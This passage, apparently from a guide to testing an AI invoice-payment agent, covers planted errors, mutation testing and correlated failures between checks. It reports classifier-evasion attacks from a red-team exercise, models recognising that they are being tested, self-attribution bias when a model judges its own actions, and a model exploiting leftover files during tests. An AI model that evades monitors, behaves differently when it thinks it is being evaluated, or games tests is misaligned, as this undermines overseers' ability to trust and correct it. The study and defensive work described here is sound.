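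The researchers made 1,084 mutants (copies with planted errors) of ten agent workflows and tested them in 29,601 agent runs. They ran each test three times and used the majority result. Three small test suites imitated common practice, and a fourth tested every agent, permitted tool, restriction and handover between agents.

| Test suite | Detected changes in the use of tools and agents (983 mutants) | Detected forbidden tool calls (177 mutants) |
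|---|---|---|
| A developer's quick tests near the start of the workflow | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| One or two tests for each agent | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| A random tenth of all tests | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| All tests | 100% | 100% |

The full suite scores 100% by construction, because the researchers counted only mutants that at least one of its tests could detect. The best small suite missed 78 of the 177 mutants that could make a forbidden call. The researchers designed the small suites as simple imitations of suites from real projects, which might do better or worse.

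On another measure, based on changes in the outcome or the order of steps, removed restrictions were the hardest fault to detect. The small suites detected only 19% to 28% of them. These mutants could not make forbidden calls, because an agent in this software also needed explicit permission to use a tool. When a mutant replaced the restriction with a permission, the call could succeed, and the small suites detected 49% to 62% of those mutants on the same measure.

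All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model. The small suites often detected a lifted restriction only because the model happened to use the forbidden tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if a model never did this, these suites would detect none of the 177 mutants. A better-behaved agent can therefore make a missing restriction harder to notice. The invoice company should have a script send a forbidden payment straight to the gate instead of waiting for its agent to attempt one.

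### Which faults to plant

Mutation analysis measures the quality of tests. Fault injection uses deliberate faults to study the system itself, for example whether it detects a fault, contains it or carries on with bad data. The results of both depend on which faults the testers choose.

De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, injected 122 faults into OpenStack, software for running cloud services. Some came from a tool with fixed rules, and others from two language models that the researchers had trained on real bugs. All three methods altered the same 20 functions in OpenStack's computing service:

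| Source of the faults | Service crashed | Operation reported success but left an unusable result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 | 4 |

The counts are small, but they suggest that different sources of faults can reveal different weaknesses. Crashes are easy to notice, but the failures in the last column, which are closer to what the invoice company should worry about, took an independent check to find. For example, the test wrote data to a new storage volume and read it back instead of relying on the message that the volume was ready. The company's equivalent is to read the simulated bank's ledger.

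Some faults had no visible effect. In the 37 functions that all three methods altered across two services, the faulty code ran in 107 of 111 tests but caused an observable failure in only 59. De Rosa and colleagues could not tell whether the other faults were harmless, the software had absorbed them, or the tests had checked the wrong places. When a planted fault has no visible effect, the company needs to find out why before it counts the result as a success or a failure.

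### Bad cases planted in live work

Mutants run in a test environment, so they can't reveal a wrong setting in the live gate or inattention among this week's auditors. To catch these problems, the company has to insert bad cases into live work.

Each morning, a script could send the live gate one payment request for every rule, designed so that only that rule should block it. The morning after the developer switched off the account check, the request with an unknown account number would pass, and the company would know something was wrong. One request per rule is enough if the rule is ordinary code, which returns the same result every time. If the company has several payment routes with separate settings, it should test each one. The gate's log should also record which rule blocked each request, because otherwise a block by a different rule could hide the fault.

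Some planted cases should start earlier, as invoices in the incoming mail, to test the agent and the gate together. These cases can't replace the scripted requests, because the gate never receives a request if the agent recognises a false invoice and refuses to pay it. A gate that relies on a model's judgement also needs many cases of each kind, because its verdicts vary.

Before planting a case, the company should record its identifier, the type of error, the correct verdict and the person responsible in a ledger that the agent, the gate and the auditors can't read. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' software recorded each injected fault in a separate file, and they removed all signs of the injection from the logs before giving them to the models. They also checked that each fault had taken effect. Without that step, a planted case that never arrived could look like one that a check had missed.

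Xu and Tao recorded a hash of their frozen tests, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. The company could do the same with each week's ledger, so that nobody can delete an embarrassing case unnoticed after seeing the results.

A planted payment must never reach the bank, even if every check fails. The gate can't guarantee this, since the test is meant to find out whether the gate works. The program that sends payments to the bank should look up each payment in the ledger and discard the planted ones. If it can't read the ledger, it should send nothing. As a second safeguard, every planted invoice should request payment to an account the company owns. If the first safeguard fails, the money moves between two of the company's accounts and the company can move it back.

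Anthropic avoided the problem in its experiment with paid testers by changing only the text of the permission prompt. Audits are also easier to test safely, because auditors review payments after the event, so the company can add a record of a payment that never took place.

Auditors act on what they find, so if a planted invoice carries a real supplier's name, staff may accuse that supplier of fraud or stop paying it. The company should use invented suppliers where it can. It should also tell auditors that a case was planted as soon as they record a verdict, before they contact anyone outside the company.

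Afterwards, the company has to remove the planted cases from its error rates, supplier histories, replay corpus and any data it uses to train models. Suppose five of the week's 200 audited payments are planted errors and staff find three. Counting those three as real errors would add 1.5 percentage points to an error rate that is really 0.25%. A planted payment could also count towards a supplier's seven-day limit and cause the gate to block a genuine invoice.

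As in the incident file, some of the planted invoices should be correct but look suspicious, so that an auditor who flags everything doesn't get a perfect score.

### Threat images in airport screening

Airports have planted errors in live work for many years. In threat image projection, software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's baggage. When the security officer reports the object, the software reveals that it was planted. Many countries require this system. Under EU rules, many airports retrain officers who find too few planted objects, and let them resume screening only after they pass a test.

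In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where officers found 88% of the objects planted in X-ray images. They asked 51 of the officers to rate how realistic 600 of these images were. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they found that officers considered 34% unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through other things in the bag or lay at an odd angle, and others were in places where no attacker would hide them. The share of unrealistic images was 65% when the object lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

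Unrealistic objects should be easier to notice, so the researchers conclude that the 88% probably overstates the share of real weapons that officers would find. They also warn that officers might learn to look for signs of a planted image instead of weapons. The score is still useful for comparing officers, since those who find more planted objects also do better on a separate certification test.

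*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report that baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of targets. That figure and the 88% come from different tests, so unrealistic images may not explain the whole gap. The gap is still a good reason not to treat a score on planted objects as the detection rate for real ones.

Planting errors also changes how people search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 81 people to look for a rare T or O among similar letters. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 ordinary trials, people found 74.4% of the ordinary targets, compared with 68.7% without the planted ones. False alarms stayed rare. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one kind of target, and people became no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking in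 a third experiment suggested that people looked first at whatever resembled the most frequently planted targets.

People improved even when nobody told them which targets were planted, probably because they came to expect more targets. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback on the planted cases, which may add to the benefit. Their advice is consistent with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, because feedback after every answer reminds people how rare errors are, while feedback on planted errors alone reminds them that errors occur.

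There is less evidence from real work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that used threat image projection detected more threats than airports that did not, but the system's performance data are classified. Chen and Howe compared breast screening methods and found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. In an earlier baggage experiment, bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets but also increased false alarms.

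The invoice company can therefore expect its auditors to improve somewhat if it plants errors, but mainly at catching the kinds it plants. If it plants only part-deliveries, its auditors may get better at spotting those but remain just as likely to miss a false inspection. Their score on planted errors would not show how often they miss false inspections. The company should vary the errors and calculate the auditors' sensitivity separately for each kind.

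### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Planted errors can also help the company estimate how many real ones its auditors missed. Suppose that auditors find 12 of 20 planted errors and six real ones. They found 60% of the planted errors, so the six are probably about 60% of the real ones. If the company planted *S* errors and auditors found *s* of them along with *r* real errors, the estimated number of real errors in the audited payments is

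*r* × *S*/*s* = 6 × 20/12 = 10.

So about four real errors went unnoticed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake after releasing some marked ones. With 200 random audits a week, the company would need about 20 weeks to come across ten wrong payments, so in this example it plants one error a week.

The estimate is rough. With 12 of 20 found, the 95% interval for the auditors' sensitivity runs from 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real errors between 8 and 16. Chance also affects how many real errors the auditors found, so the full uncertainty is wider. Measuring a sensitivity of 60% to within five percentage points would take about 370 planted errors, or nearly a year and a half at five a week.

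More planted errors won't help if they are easier to find than real ones. If auditors recognise a share *p* of real errors and a share *q* of planted ones, the estimate tends towards

true number of errors × *p*/*q*.

If planted errors are twice as likely to be found as real ones, the estimate will be half the true number. In the example, there would be 20 real errors instead of the estimated ten, and auditors would have missed 14 of them. The airport study suggests that such underestimates are likely.

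The company can test whether its planted errors look real by mixing them with past real errors and asking staff to pick out the planted ones. If staff do much better than chance, the planted errors need to be more realistic. Planted errors that pass this test may still be easier to catch than real ones.

A better test uses evidence that arrives after the audit. Suppose stock counts and suppliers' statements later show that 15 of the audited payments were wrong, and the auditors had flagged six of them. They would have found 40% of the real errors but 60% of the planted ones. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. If it persisted as more evidence came in, the company should use the lower figure. This comparison still leaves out errors that no later evidence reveals, such as an inspection that never took place.

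Real errors also make good models for planted ones. The company can copy them, change the names and amounts, and put them back into the audit queue. It should include errors that auditors missed the first time, because a test using only errors they had caught would be too easy.

None of this covers an error nobody has thought of. The company would not have planted a false inspection invoice before it discovered its first one, so the estimate would have been too low even if the errors it did plant were perfectly realistic.

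### Attacks planted in coding sessions

Anthropic used planted attacks to improve auto mode. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work.

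Apollo tested the new version of the classifier on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

It was worth repeating the attacks that the old version had caught, as well as those it had missed. If the old version missed 12% of the second set, the new one would miss about

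0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%.

The newly caught attacks would lower the miss rate by 6 percentage points, and the newly missed ones would raise it by 1.8. A test that reran only the previously missed attacks would have overstated the improvement.

The reported fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% may slightly overstate the gain, because it covers both sets, including the attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. Anthropic also doesn't report how many acceptable actions the new version blocked in this exercise, which matters because a stricter classifier would catch more attacks but also block more acceptable actions.

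Neither figure applies to real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The main cause of the real misses in March was that the gate wrongly assumed a user's consent, and a gate could get better at catching these attacks while still making that mistake as often as before.

The invoice company can copy the procedure. It should show its developers some of the planted invoices that the gate missed, then test the repair on the rest and on invoices that the gate had handled correctly.

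### Models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise a planted invoice as a test, just as airport officers sometimes recognise a planted image. Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour by replaying real conversations, also gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional evaluations, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`.

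A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated for such behaviour in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of replayed real conversations. According to the researchers' grading, this awareness was also more likely to affect its decisions in the tests than in the replayed conversations.

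Suppose the invoice gate's model recognises 99% of planted invoices and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. It misses 5% of bad payments when it treats an invoice as a test and 20% when it does not. The company would measure a miss rate of about 5% on planted invoices, but the true rate on real ones would be about 19%. Planting fewer invoices wouldn't solve this, because the model can recognise each one from its contents.

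The replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real use. On all three of the researchers' measures of test awareness, their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The company should therefore start with a real invoice and change only what makes it wrong, keeping the layout, wording and usual untidiness.

The company can then ask a model to distinguish the planted invoices from real invoices that contained errors. If the real invoices were correct, the model might succeed just by noticing which ones were wrong. If the model can still pick out the planted invoices, the company should treat the gate's score on them as a best case. The daily test of the account rule doesn't have this problem, because a rule written in ordinary code can't distinguish a test from a real request unless something in the request marks it as a test.

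## Which failures does each layer catch, and do the layers fail together?

In the constructed example, the company faces four failures and has four layers of checks. The table assumes 200 random audits a week.

| Failure | Property tests | Replay corpus | Sampled audit | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double payment after a time-out | Caught, if the simulated bank can settle a request late | Invisible, because the recorded replies contain no late settlement | Sometimes caught, if the sample includes one of the two payments and the auditor looks for the other | Invisible in live work, but a mutant shows whether the property tests would notice |
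| Worse judgement on part-deliveries | Invisible, because every payment obeys the rules | Caught before release, if the corpus has enough part-deliveries | Sometimes caught, because the sample includes one in about half of all weeks | Invisible in live work, but a planted part-delivery shows whether auditors would notice |
| New kind of fraud | Invisible, because it breaks no rule | Invisible, because no past invoice resembles it | Sometimes caught, after 40 false payments on average if auditors never overlook one | Invisible, because nobody can plant an error they haven't thought of |
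| Safety rule switched off | Invisible, because the tests run on a copy of the gate with standard settings | Invisible, because the company replays invoices when the agent changes, not when someone edits a setting | Sometimes caught, but rarely, because the rule used to block only six payments a year | Caught the next morning, by a request that only this rule should block |

The human audit is the only layer that can find all four failures, but it doesn't find any of them reliably. Planted errors test the other layers, so they can't find a wrong payment in live work. They catch the last failure only because that failure is a broken check.

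### Preventing a loss and noticing one

Property tests and replay can stop a failure before release, and the gate can stop a payment before it goes out. An audit comes after the money has gone, so it can only prevent later losses of the same kind.

Suppose the false inspections would continue for a year, at five a week, if nobody noticed them. If auditors recognise 60% of the wrong payments they examine, the company will make about 65 of the 260 wrong payments before anyone notices, and avoid the other 195. The audit therefore reduces losses from a repeated failure, but it saves nothing when the failure is a single mistaken payment of $500,000, even if an auditor finds the mistake the same week.

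If the gate misses 17% of wrong payments, 17% of them go out, however good the audit is. The share of wrong payments that get through is therefore the gate's miss rate, not that rate multiplied by the audit's.

Monitoring live systems has a similar weakness. In its guide to evaluating agents, Anthropic notes that problems reach users before the developers know about them. Automated tests avoid this, but Anthropic warns that they can create false confidence if they don't match real use. A company needs both, and should report separately how many errors it prevents and how quickly it notices the rest.

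### Why two checks miss the same errors

Suppose two checks examine the same wrong payments, and their miss rates are *a* and *b*. If their misses are independent, they both miss a share *ab*. In general,

share missed by both = *ab* + covariance.

The covariance is positive if payments that get past one check are more likely than average to get past the other.

This can happen even if neither check influences the other. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explain it with a "difficulty function" for each check. θ_A(*i*) is the probability that check A misses fault *i*, and θ_B(*i*) is the probability that check B does. If the checks work independently on each fault, the share of faults that both miss is the average of θ_A(*i*) × θ_B(*i*) over all faults, which equals *ab* plus the covariance of the two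 difficulty functions.

For example, suppose half of the wrong payments are easy to spot and half are hard. Two checks each miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, so each misses 40% overall. If their misses were independent across all the wrong payments, both would miss 16%. If their misses are independent only within each group, both miss 1% of the easy payments and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% overall. If the second check instead missed 70% of the payments that are easy for the first check and 10% of those that are hard for the first check, it would still miss 40% overall, but both checks would miss only 7%.

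Cases that are hard for one check are often hard for another because both checks lack the same evidence. A false inspection leaves no delivery note, so that evidence is missing for the agent, for a model that acts as a gate, and for an auditor who reads only the file. Phoning the factory is a different kind of check because it doesn't depend on the file.

Running the same check twice is the least favourable case. The two difficulty functions are identical, so their covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. The second run therefore never finds more faults than it would if the two runs were independent, and it finds fewer if some faults are harder to find than others.

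Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs, using faults from real signalling work. Twenty-seven students looked for them by reading the code, and 36 by testing how the program behaved. The table gives the share of faults missed:

| Method | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads the code | 41.2% | 44.0% |
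| One person tests the program | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two people read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people test the program | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reads and one tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One reads and one tests, if misses were independent across faults | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, combining code reading with testing was better than using either method twice. The covariance was slightly positive in the first program and negative in the second, where the combination did better than independence would predict. The methods had different weaknesses. Code readers missed 70% of the faults involving a particular kind of train route, while testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, code readers missed 33% and testers 55%.

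Littlewood and colleagues calculated the combined results from the miss rates for each fault, rather than having students work in pairs. Each program had only eight faults, so a different selection could have changed the sign of the covariance. The advantage of combining methods is more convincing because it appeared in both programs.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives enough detail to calculate how often people and auto mode missed the same dangerous command:

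| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 910 of the 1,053 commands (86.4%), and auto mode missed 116 (11.0%). If their misses had been independent, 9.5% of the commands would have got past both. The observed figure was 10.4%, so the covariance was about 0.9 percentage points. Together they blocked the other 89.6%.

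The difference looks small because auto mode alone blocked 89.0% of the commands, which left only 116 for the testers to catch. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those. They caught six, so the overlap removed more than half of what they would have added.

The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If all 1,053 cases were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, the evidence for a general overlap between the testers and auto mode is weaker.

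These figures combine the counts after the fact, and Anthropic did not test people and auto mode working together. If they did work together, people might see fewer prompts and read them more carefully, but they might also assume that anything auto mode had allowed was safe. The real combined rate could therefore be higher or lower than 89.6%.

The counts also provide a test of capture-recapture, a way to estimate how many errors two checks have both missed without planting any. If one check finds *n*₁ errors, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

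*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 143 × 937 / 137 ≈ 978.

Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, or 96%. If it blocked the same share of all dangerous commands, its 937 blocks imply a total of about 978. Testers and auto mode together caught 943, so the estimate is that both missed 35, but they actually missed 110.

Even with the usual 95% margin for chance, about 30 commands either way, the estimate falls short of the true total of 1,053. The method assumes that the two checks find errors independently, in which case they would have had about 127 commands in common. They had ten more than that, which was enough to make the estimate of missed commands less than a third of the true number.

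The invoice company can use this formula if two auditors review the same payments separately, but it should treat the result as a probable minimum. Unlike the estimate from planted errors, capture-recapture doesn't require realistic fakes. Both methods leave out errors that neither check can recognise.

### The Swiss cheese model

Anthropic's January 2026 guide compares evaluation methods to the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering. Each layer is a slice with holes, and a failure gets through only if every layer misses it.

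The company's property tests can find the double payment but not poor judgement on part-deliveries, and replay can do the reverse, so more of one would not make up for the absence of the other.

Layers often miss the same failure for a shared reason, such as missing evidence, and the number of layers doesn't show how often this happens. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that slipped past auto mode, so the guide's claim that "failures that slip through one layer are caught by another" is too optimistic as a general statement.

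The comparison also doesn't fit audits, which don't stand between the failure and the harm as the slices do. And while the slices are fixed, adding one layer can make another worse. For example, staff may check payments less carefully if they expect a new gate to catch the errors.

Elsewhere in the guide, Anthropic does warn about dependence within a single layer. If several runs of a test fail because the computer has too little memory, those failures aren't independent evidence about the agent. Shared files can also inflate results. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history left by earlier attempts.

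The same problem can occur between layers. If the invoice company uses one simulated bank for both its property tests and its replays, and that bank never settles a payment late, both layers will miss the double payment. The company should compare the simulator with the real bank's records, especially for requests that timed out, before it relies on either result.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

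Checks by different models may not be independent, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

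Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel of models provides. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.39 on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

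All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help, because the seven remaining judges were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more similar.

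Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on another test with definite right answers. Ten human judgements were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones in the sentence tests, but this comparison favours people because human judgements also defined the right answers.

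Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

For two checks with miss rates *a* and *b* and error correlation ρ, the earlier formula becomes

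share missed by both = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose the invoice company uses two models as gates, each of which misses 17% of wrong payments, and blocks a payment if either model flags it. One model alone would miss about 3.4 of the week's 20 wrong payments. If the two models' errors were independent, both would miss 2.9% of wrong payments, or about 0.6 of the 20. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 10.8%, or about 2.2. That correlation comes from a different task, so the company would have to measure its own.

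Adding a less similar model to a panel doesn't necessarily make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. On the first dataset, a mixed panel of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models above. The small models' errors were more independent but also much more frequent. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

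Similar results hold for programs that models write. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Voting among five solutions raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That gain was only 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure was below 30% when all the solutions came from the same model. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages or instructions.

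### One specification behind rules and tests

If the gate and its tests come from the same written policy, a mistake in the policy affects both. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) show how far a shared specification can undermine separate work. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote missile defence software from one specification. They used coding agents to produce 48 programs that passed an initial test, and ran all of them on a million random inputs.

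At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made errors on the same two of the specification's 15 conditions. These conditions required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. A few other failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure an angle.

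Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very faulty program accounted for more than half of the 387, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed faults peculiar to one program but not those shared by most of the group.

Tests can also inherit mistakes from the code they are meant to check. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) gave five models programming tasks for which the researchers had already collected faulty solutions. When a model wrote tests after the faulty code in the same conversation, the tests detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Both figures are low because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find.

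The tests often triggered a fault without reporting it, which suggests that they were written to expect the wrong result. Showing the model both the code and the task description was little better than showing it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't solve the problem either.

The invoice company should therefore have someone write the tests from the payment policy before seeing the gate's code. If a model writes them, it should do so in a new conversation. These tests won't catch mistakes in the policy itself, as with the payment in instalments, so a person who knows the contracts should write some of the expected results separately. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) similarly evaluates the final code with hand-written tests that no model sees.

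### One model as agent, gate and grader

A model that checks its own actions may judge them too kindly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action in different settings. The models tended to rate it as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

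The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself. A developer who tests a gate only on a fixed set of examples, written by people or other models, may therefore overestimate how well the gate will judge its own agent. The bias also affected wrong code more than right code. When the model rated code changes in a new conversation, it almost always rated a working change above a failing one. When it rated a change in the same reply that produced it, this fell to 89% of comparisons.

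The company should start a new conversation for each gate decision and present the payment as a request to review. This removes the effect of the payment appearing as the model's own work, but it doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge. The company should also test the gate on payments that its own agent has proposed.

The same gaps can distort the grading of replays. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistakes. If the company uses its agent's model to label past invoices, the labels will probably hide some of the agent's errors. Labeling with a different model may help a little, but later evidence, such as a stock count, is better.

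### One corpus for tuning and testing

Developers may use the same file of incidents to improve the agent, adjust the gate and test both. The agent and the gate will then tend to do well on the same kinds of invoice and badly on the same other kinds, which increases the covariance. The test won't show this, because it contains only the kinds the developers have already worked on.

As with the replay corpus, the company should keep some test cases that developers never see. To reduce the overlap itself, developers can tune the agent on one part of the remaining cases and the gate on another. Cases from the same supplier or the same fraud should stay together, because otherwise a near-copy of a test case may be used for tuning. Before developers start fixing new errors from the weekly audit, the company should add those errors to the test set to learn whether the current checks would have caught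 them.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure how often its layers fail together, the company has to test them on the same errors. Normally it can't, because auditors review only payments the gate has allowed. With planted errors, it can show the auditors every case, including those the gate blocked, by giving them records of payments that never took place.

Suppose a team plants 100 wrong invoices and runs all of them past both the gate and the auditors. The gate misses 20, the auditors miss 40, and both miss 15. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss only eight. The auditors find 60% of all the planted errors, but only five of the 20 that the gate missed, or 25%.

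The second figure is the one that applies to live work, because the auditors never see the errors that the gate stops. If the company divides its confirmed errors by 60% instead of 25%, its estimate of the true number will be less than half of what it should be. With only 20 cases, the 95% interval for the auditors' sensitivity runs from 11% to 47%. The company can narrow this interval by planting more errors of kinds that the gate has already missed, since errors that the gate blocks are little help in measuring how well auditors catch those that get through.

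## When should results stop a release or allow less human review?

A company should decide what a failed check will lead to before the check fails. Otherwise, the developers of a new version may end up deciding, under time pressure, whether six overpaid part-deliveries are bad enough to delay it. The invoice company in the constructed example uses this timetable:

| When | What the company runs | Who decides | What happens on failure |
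|---|---|---|---|
| At each change to code, instructions or settings | Property tests, the incident file, and mutants of any rule that changed | Nobody; the block is automatic | The change doesn't go in |
| Before each release | Both versions on the same past invoices, whole tasks in the tool simulator, and a week in shadow mode | The head of finance | The old version stays |
| Each morning | One forbidden request for every rule, and a comparison of the bank's ledger with the gate's log | Nobody; the stop is automatic | The agent stops paying until someone finds the cause |
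| Each week | 200 audits, plus planted errors | The head of audit | Staff approve every payment before it goes out |
| After an incident | A search for similar payments, then new tests | The head of finance | The agent makes no payments of that kind until the new tests pass |

The tests run at each change use a copy of the live settings, because tests with standard settings would again miss a developer switching off the account check. Any auditor can stop the agent, but only the head of finance can restart it, because a needless stop delays some payments while a mistaken restart can lose money permanently.

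### Hard rules and error limits

If a property test finds a way to pay an invoice twice, the company blocks the release, however rare the fault seems. One counterexample proves that the fault exists, and its usual frequency is a poor guide to the damage it could do. Normally, few requests time out and then settle late, but if the bank's systems slow down, hundreds might do so within an hour. A fraudster who discovers a gap in the account check can also use it repeatedly. Sometimes the rule itself is wrong, as with the supplier whose contract allows two instalments. Developers still shouldn't just skip the failing test, and whoever owns the payment policy should correct the rule and its tests.

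The same standard wouldn't work for judgement. Every version will misjudge some invoices, so a ban on errors would block even a version that makes half as many as the old one. The company needs a limit instead, which it can calculate from the loss it is willing to accept:

highest acceptable error rate = acceptable yearly loss / (payments a year × average loss per error).

The agent makes 416,000 payments a year. If a wrong payment costs $600 on average and the company will accept losses of $250,000 a year, at most 0.1% of payments can be wrong. The current error rate of 0.25% costs about $624,000 a year.

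A similar calculation shows when human approval is worth its cost. Suppose approving a payment takes $3 of staff time and a wrong payment loses $600. If staff caught every error, approval would pay for itself once the error rate exceeded $3/$600, or 0.5%. If they caught only 60%, the break-even rate would be 0.83%, so 0.5% is a cautious threshold for requiring approval.

An average loss of $600 is a poor guide to the risk from the largest payments. One mistaken payment of $500,000 would equal two years of acceptable losses, so payments over $50,000 should still require staff approval, whatever the overall error rate.

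Replaying a uniform sample of 2,000 past invoices can't show that a new version meets the 0.1% limit, because even if the version made no wrong payments, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 0.15%. The company can use replay to block a clearly worse version, but it has to gather the remaining evidence in live work, with staff still approving payments.

### A test that can stop early

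Suppose a new version of the agent has passed replay, and staff approve each of its 8,000 weekly payments before it goes out. The company wants to end this approval if the agent's error rate is 0.1%, but keep it if the rate is 0.5%. It accepts a 5% risk of making the wrong decision in either case. Each week, auditors thoroughly check a random sample of 200 of the agent's proposed payments. They judge each one as the agent proposed it, so errors that staff corrected still count against the agent.

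The statistician Abraham Wald developed a suitable method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. After *n* audits with *k* errors, the company calculates how much more likely this result would be at an error rate of 0.5% than at 0.1%:

ratio = (0.005/0.001)ᵏ × (0.995/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, the company keeps full approval. If it falls to 1/19, the company ends approval for ordinary payments. The audits continue while the ratio is between these values. An error multiplies the ratio by five and a clean audit lowers it by 0.4%, so it takes about 401 clean audits to cancel one error.

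| Errors so far | Audits needed to end approval | Keep approval if the errors occur within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 734 | – |
| 1 | 1,137 | – |
| 2 | 1,539 | the first 70 audits |
| 3 | 1,941 | the first 472 audits |
| 4 | 2,343 | the first 874 audits |

At 200 audits a week, the company could stop requiring approval in the fourth week if auditors found no errors in 734 audits. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has only a 48% chance of achieving this. For such an agent, the test takes about 1,150 audits on average, or six weeks, including cases where auditors find errors and continue. A test with a fixed number of audits and the same two risks would need about 1,830.

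At the agent's old error rate of 0.25%, the two results are roughly equally likely. The company should therefore choose the two rates so that it would accept either decision for an agent whose error rate falls between them.

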